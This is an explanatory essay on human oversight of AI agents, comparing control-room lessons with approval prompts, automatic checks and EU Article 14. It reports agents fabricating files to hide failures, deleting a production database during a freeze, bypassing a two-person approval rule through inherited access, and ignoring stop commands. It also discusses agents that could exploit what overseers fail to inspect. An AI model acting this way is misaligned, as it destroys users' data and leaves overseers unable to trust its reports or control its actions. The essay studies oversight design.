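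Supervision becomes harder when one person runs several agents. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who may have seven agent terminals open at once, none of which shows how a decision in one affects the work in another. He suggests borrowing from strategy games, which give players an overview of many moving units and let them zoom in where they are needed. EDF's wall diagram gave reactor crews a similar overview.

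### Checking the finished work

People do most of their checking after the agent has finished, when there may be a lot to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. At ten seconds a line, reading 10,000 lines would take nearly 28 hours.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Some mistakes caused a visible failure, while others, like the receipt error, passed the available checks. The researchers recorded participants' on-screen actions, gaze and heart activity. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the mistakes that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread evidence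 of the fault.

Bainbridge's demand that automation "fail obviously" therefore has some direct support from people working with agents. But no alarm signals an agent's mistakes, so someone has to devise a way to reveal them. In the receipt example, the developer would need to add a test customer who orders twice.

Passi and Singh found similar problems in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all, and its answer happened to fall within the permitted margin. For example, if three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second, the group average is 10, the same as the second fly's speed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they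 looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked a simple plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. Like the water tank display that exposes any leak, the plot can reveal many different faults without anyone having to predict them. But it would still look plausible if every label were shifted by one video frame. An agent can cause this error when it moves data between two of the team's programming languages, because one counts from zero and the other from one.

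Passi and Singh argue that to oversee an agent effectively, people must understand it, observe its work, have control over it and intervene in time. They think agent builders concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Their cases, which come mainly from one laboratory, show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

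### Overseers who redo the work

People may also be unsure what overseeing an AI involves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops with 12 people who had marked students' work before. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Most began by marking every answer again themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

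They then designed screens for the job. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers because it would lead people to mark each one again. All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers so they could focus on the important ones, such as those that decided whether a student passed. Several participants wanted to see how confident the AI was in each mark, which would help them find doubtful marks but not confident mistakes. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that their agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time but still sounded very confident.

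The AI in the workshops only gave marks and did not act as an agent, and nobody tested the paper designs. But the workshops show that people told to oversee an AI can end up redoing the whole job if nobody tells them which errors matter or how much to check.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. Approving actions for long periods tires people, and delegating the work leaves them out of practice when they have to step in, as Bainbridge argued about industrial plants.

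Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Companies commonly train AI models on people's reactions to them. If tired overseers approve confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, and a company counts those approvals as success, training will produce more such plans. Overseers will then have even less reason to look closely.

The evidence for each step differs a great deal:

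| Claim | Evidence from people using agents | Evidence from chatbots or older automation |
|---|---|---|
| People pay less attention as approvals accumulate | Anthropic's trial with testers | Long-standing research on complacency |
| People understand work less when they delegate it | One experiment with coding agents, and developers' own accounts | Early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI |
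| Skills fade over months or years | Mostly users' own accounts | Research on other automated systems |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None yet; Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" | People prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them |

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* summarises the experiment in the second row, by Balepur and colleagues. Coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. They lost most of their initial advantage when they later had to extend the program without the agent. This shows a loss of understanding of one program and doesn't establish that people became worse programmers.

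A tired overseer can recover after a break, but one who has lost skill needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks and rotating staff between tasks to counter tiredness, and regular work without AI to preserve skills. They also suggest having overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's output, and planting known errors in the agent's work to check whether overseers notice. They acknowledge that measuring attention this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike interfaces that slow them down.

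They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often could be a sign of adaptation, but nobody has shown that these users catch more mistakes.

Samir Passi co-wrote this paper as well as the interview study with Dhanorkar and the laboratory study with Singh, so agreement among the three papers is weaker support than agreement among three separate teams would be.

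### Would fewer prompts be safer?

If people approve almost everything, asking them less often may weaken oversight only slightly and leave them more attention for the decisions that matter. Anthropic's new default for Claude Code uses an AI model to check each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

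The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the trial, or 89%. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. The trial compared only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Users also need to know how often the automatic check blocks harmless work to judge it fully.

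Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted that the automatic check was better than constant approval prompts but noted that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

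People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan gave 113 people without a professional software background a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private financial data. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an automatic check, and a third set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information.

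The published figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, the automatic check blocked about 54%, and people with their own rules blocked about 40%. Those approving each action may have done much better than Anthropic's testers because more than a third of the actions were overreach and they had just practised judging examples. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to daily use and makes it much harder to stay alert.

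Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts aren't enough to make people more careful. Setting rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, mostly because five of the 18 actions fell outside the rules and ran automatically. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and they then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Setting rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with rules approved more.

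Other studies give some support for keeping people involved. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites research on three systems in which agents performed better when people could steer them than when they worked alone. But people can steer an agent without approving every step. Adomaitis describes a two-week trial in which a group of agents got stuck in loops when every intermediate result had to be perfect before work could continue. They made progress once they could leave small faults for later. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests checking at a few useful stopping points instead of after every step.

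Review by exception requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an exception, which is the problem Dekker and Woods found in free flight. A check for dangerous commands would probably miss the receipt error, since editing a few lines of the shop's code is what the developer asked for. Removing the prompts would save the developer some clicks, but they would still have to think of the case where a customer orders twice.

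## Which lessons carry over to AI oversight, and which do not?

People who use AI agents run into problems that a reactor operator would recognise. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 incidents involving chatbots, voice assistants and agents, collected from two public databases. In 38 of them, users could not tell what the system was doing, had done or was about to do. In 81, they could not easily pause, redirect or limit it. The databases hold only publicised cases, so these counts don't show how common the failures are. The cases still help to test which control room lessons apply.

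| Control room lesson | Counterpart for an AI agent | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the actual state, not the command | Read the result from the files, accounts or database the agent changed | Yes, for code, where tools display the changed lines |
| Show when monitoring has failed | Send test events through automatic checks, and plant errors for human reviewers | Mostly proposals, although Anthropic planted dangerous commands in a trial |
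| Limit alarms | Ask for fewer approvals, or review work in batches | Yes, in daily use, with mixed results in trials |
| Make modes visible | Always display what the agent is allowed to do | Partly. Trials have compared permission settings, not whether users notice which one is on |
| Test with real users on hard scenarios | Give users an agent that makes hidden mistakes | Yes, mainly for coding |
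| Introduce authority in stages | Widen permissions as checked work accumulates | Informally, by users themselves |

### The agent's report and the real result

At Three Mile Island, the light for the relief valve showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. An agent's closing summary can be less reliable than that light, because a language model writes it and may misreport both the command and the result. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach.

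An oversight interface should therefore get its information from whatever the agent changes. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a user asked Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. A list of the files, read from the disk and shown before the deletion, would have given the user a chance to object.

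Mitchell and colleagues propose checking agents' summaries against raw logs of their actions. They also suggest setting an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether the agent reports that it can't do it. Researchers have run tests like this, which measure how accurate an agent's reports are, but not whether users make better decisions when they see the summaries compared with the logs.

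### When the monitoring fails

FirstEnergy's operators took an empty alarm list to mean that the grid had no problems. A user can make the same mistake if an agent's log stops recording or its automatic safety check crashes. A heartbeat would work here too. Every few minutes, a separate program could submit a harmless test action that the check should block, and warn the user if the action went through.

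The user is also part of the monitoring, and can stop paying attention without anyone noticing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's work, which would check that reviewers are still paying attention, much as a heartbeat signal checks that a system is still running. Even a few planted errors could be informative. A reviewer who is attentive enough to catch 90% of them would have a 1% chance of missing two in a row. An inattentive reviewer who catches 14%, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, would have a 74% chance. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may start trying to score well on the measure. Reviewers could learn to spot the planted errors and still miss real ones.

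### Prompts and permissions

Most approval prompts require a click when there is no problem, so an alarm engineer would remove many of them. Automatic checks are one replacement. They did far better than people in Anthropic's trial but slightly worse in Yan's. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before review, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. This suits edits to a document, but if the work includes sending an email, the review comes too late to stop it.

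For an AI agent, the equivalent of a mode is the set of actions it is currently allowed to take, such as reading files, changing them or spending money. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A label showing that the agent could spend money might have warned him.

Such a label helps only if it is accurate. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during a freeze, although the company's founder had told it to change nothing. Engineers build a plant's modes into its control system, but an instruction to an agent is only text for the model to process. A screen that displayed "freeze" would have had the same flaw as the relief valve light, showing what had been ordered rather than what was happening. Software outside the model has to enforce the freeze, for example by cutting off the agent's access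 to the database.

An AI agent can also gain more access than anyone intended. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### Trials and staged authority

AI companies can run much larger trials than nuclear plants, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. But Wang and colleagues point out that standard safety tests for agents keep the user's role fixed and measure only whether the model behaved safely. These tests leave out what the user knew, when the user could have stopped the agent, and whether the user could undo the result.

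*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes prototype AI assistants that licensed pilots and controllers tried in simulations. One directs a lone pilot to the relevant instruments after a sudden event, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. Another does routine tasks in a control tower unless the controller vetoes them. The design teams worked through a list of 165 human factors requirements and accepted it as a way of working. This shows that the list is usable, but not that the assistants are safe. The assistants do narrow jobs, so the results may not apply to general-purpose agents.

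The same paper describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's six categories of AI authority. The lowest covers software that supports a person's work, and the highest covers AI that runs everything and doesn't allow anyone to intervene. The biggest change comes in the middle, between an AI that completes tasks on request and one that can take the initiative.

With many agents, a user can make a similar jump by changing a setting. Some Claude Code users already extend its authority gradually as they gain experience, but they rely only on their own impressions. A more careful approach would be to decide in advance how much checked work an agent must complete before it gets wider permissions, withdraw access when a job ends, and reconsider permissions when the model changes.

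### What a reactor has that an agent lacks

Because water follows known physical laws, a mass balance exposes leaks that nobody foresaw, but no comparable law describes how an AI agent behaves. The agent's model also changes with each release, so what users have learned about its mistakes can suddenly be out of date.

Designers can sometimes find a constraint in the task instead. In the online shop whose agent blocked second receipts, every order should produce exactly one receipt. A display of both totals might show 100 orders and 97 receipts, which would reveal the mistake even if no one had anticipated a customer ordering twice in a day. But the mistake would show up only after the first few customers had failed to get a receipt. And a task such as writing a report has no totals to compare.

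People who oversee AI agents often lack the training of control-room operators. Nuclear plants select their operators and train them on simulators, and regulators license them. Wang and colleagues note that research on supervisory control dealt with trained operators of fixed-function automation, while ordinary users give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 papers on overseeing automated systems. One, on remote ship monitoring, found that skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms. An interface that depends on such judgement will probably work less well for someone new to using agents.

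Unlike valves, agents may also adapt to their overseers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if an agent can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect, it can choose plans or explanations that hide problems there. They cite evidence that agents conceal failures, but present exploiting an overseer's habits only as a risk. If agents do this, an interface that worked well in a trial could become less effective with use, even if its users stay alert.

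### Where software has the advantage

The flight recorder at Strasbourg had not stored the autopilot's mode, so investigators had to infer it. An agent's software can record every command and every change to a file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes permanent logs and tools for replaying incidents in its example of oversight for air traffic control. But a log does not show what the agent would do next time, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. The paper also points out that controllers can't pause an aircraft in flight, whereas many agents can wait between steps.

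AI companies can also learn from use much faster than control room designers can. Suppose an interface misleads its user once in 1,000 sessions. In a control room with three sessions a day, one per shift, this would happen about once a year. With an AI agent used in 100,000 sessions a day, it would happen about 100 times on the first day, and the company might correct the interface that week. One correction to the air traffic system STARS was expected to take months.

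If the mistake is irreversible, the same speed means 100 people suffer harm on the first day. In one incident described by Wang and colleagues, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent kept deleting a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents, and that effective oversight may be impossible when an agent takes irreversible actions.

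Designers can make more actions reversible by keeping deleted files for a month or holding outgoing messages for a few minutes. But nobody can make a password secret again once an agent has published it, so irreversible actions like that need testing and restrictions beforehand, as they would in a plant.

### A framework for oversight

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, human factors, philosophy and law. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person in front of a screen is not enough.

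The framework separates the task from its oversight, and divides oversight into at least three layers. For example, a hospital may use AI to look for bleeding in brain scans:

- In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects a mistaken report before it affects the patient.
- In the systemic layer, a developer notices that accuracy is falling over many scans and retrains the model.
- In the compliance layer, an officer who sees a pattern in patient reports can order that retraining.

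People in each layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. To monitor well, they need the right information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the ability and authority to act, and an action that will work in the circumstances. These conditions help show where oversight breaks down. In the receipt example, the developer has the information and the authority, but may not notice the faulty line or realise what it means.

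The researchers turned the framework into a template for organisations to fill in. One entry covers how the oversight tools might fail, for example through delayed data. At FirstEnergy, filling in that entry might have led someone to ask what operators would see if the alarm software stopped.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed that two people shared formal responsibility and each might leave a problem to the other. These were exercises on paper, so they show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they don't show whether it reduces harm. The researchers acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible when many agents interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them.

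### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that fixes an online shop's receipts would probably not be classed as high-risk.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

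- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

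These duties were to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish detailed guidance on how to comply.

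Providers will need that guidance because the Act contains few specifications for technical design and leaves them to choose suitable measures, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained in a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People who use AI privately have no duty to oversee it, so the Act does not require them to be trained as operators.

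An agent can be difficult to stop safely. If someone halts it while it is moving customer records between two databases, some records may end up in both and others in neither. Programmers can prevent this by making the move all-or-nothing, so that an interruption cancels it completely, but only if they control both databases.

### Should AI companies copy control rooms?

Supporters of applying control-room lessons to AI argue that the people doing the oversight have not changed. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* applies to AI both Bainbridge's warnings about staying vigilant, taking over suddenly and losing skills, and aviation's experience of pilots who trusted the autopilot too much. It suggests asking when an AI should monitor a person, as a spell checker does, instead of the reverse. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many supposedly new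 problems in overseeing AI "are not so new at all". *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* adds that the industry waited for experience with glass cockpits, but that AI is developing too fast for it to do so again.

Critics worry that familiar safeguards will make people feel safer than they are. Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their failure types at both low and high autonomy, and report that keeping autonomy low, requiring approvals and testing the model would each have missed some of the failures. Their databases don't record failures that approvals prevented, so the findings show gaps in the safeguards but don't show that the safeguards are useless. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do it, and may be blamed for other people's design decisions.

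*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that regulation researchers who look to the NRC and the FAA as models tend to recommend adapting them rather than copying them, partly because AI systems are opaque and their safety goals may be unclear.

The lessons about people are the most likely to carry over, because Anthropic's testers and the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed problems much as research on older automation would predict. Lessons that depend on predictable equipment are harder to apply, because the interface can't show a reliable state or mode unless software outside the AI model checks or enforces it.

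The critics' strongest point, which Bainbridge also made, is that people can't step in when a failure unfolds within seconds, as when an agent deletes a database in nine seconds. If a company adds a reviewer and a stop button without testing whether the reviewer can use it in time, it skips the kind of trial the NRC expects for a new control room. Article 14 does not explicitly call for any trial with users.
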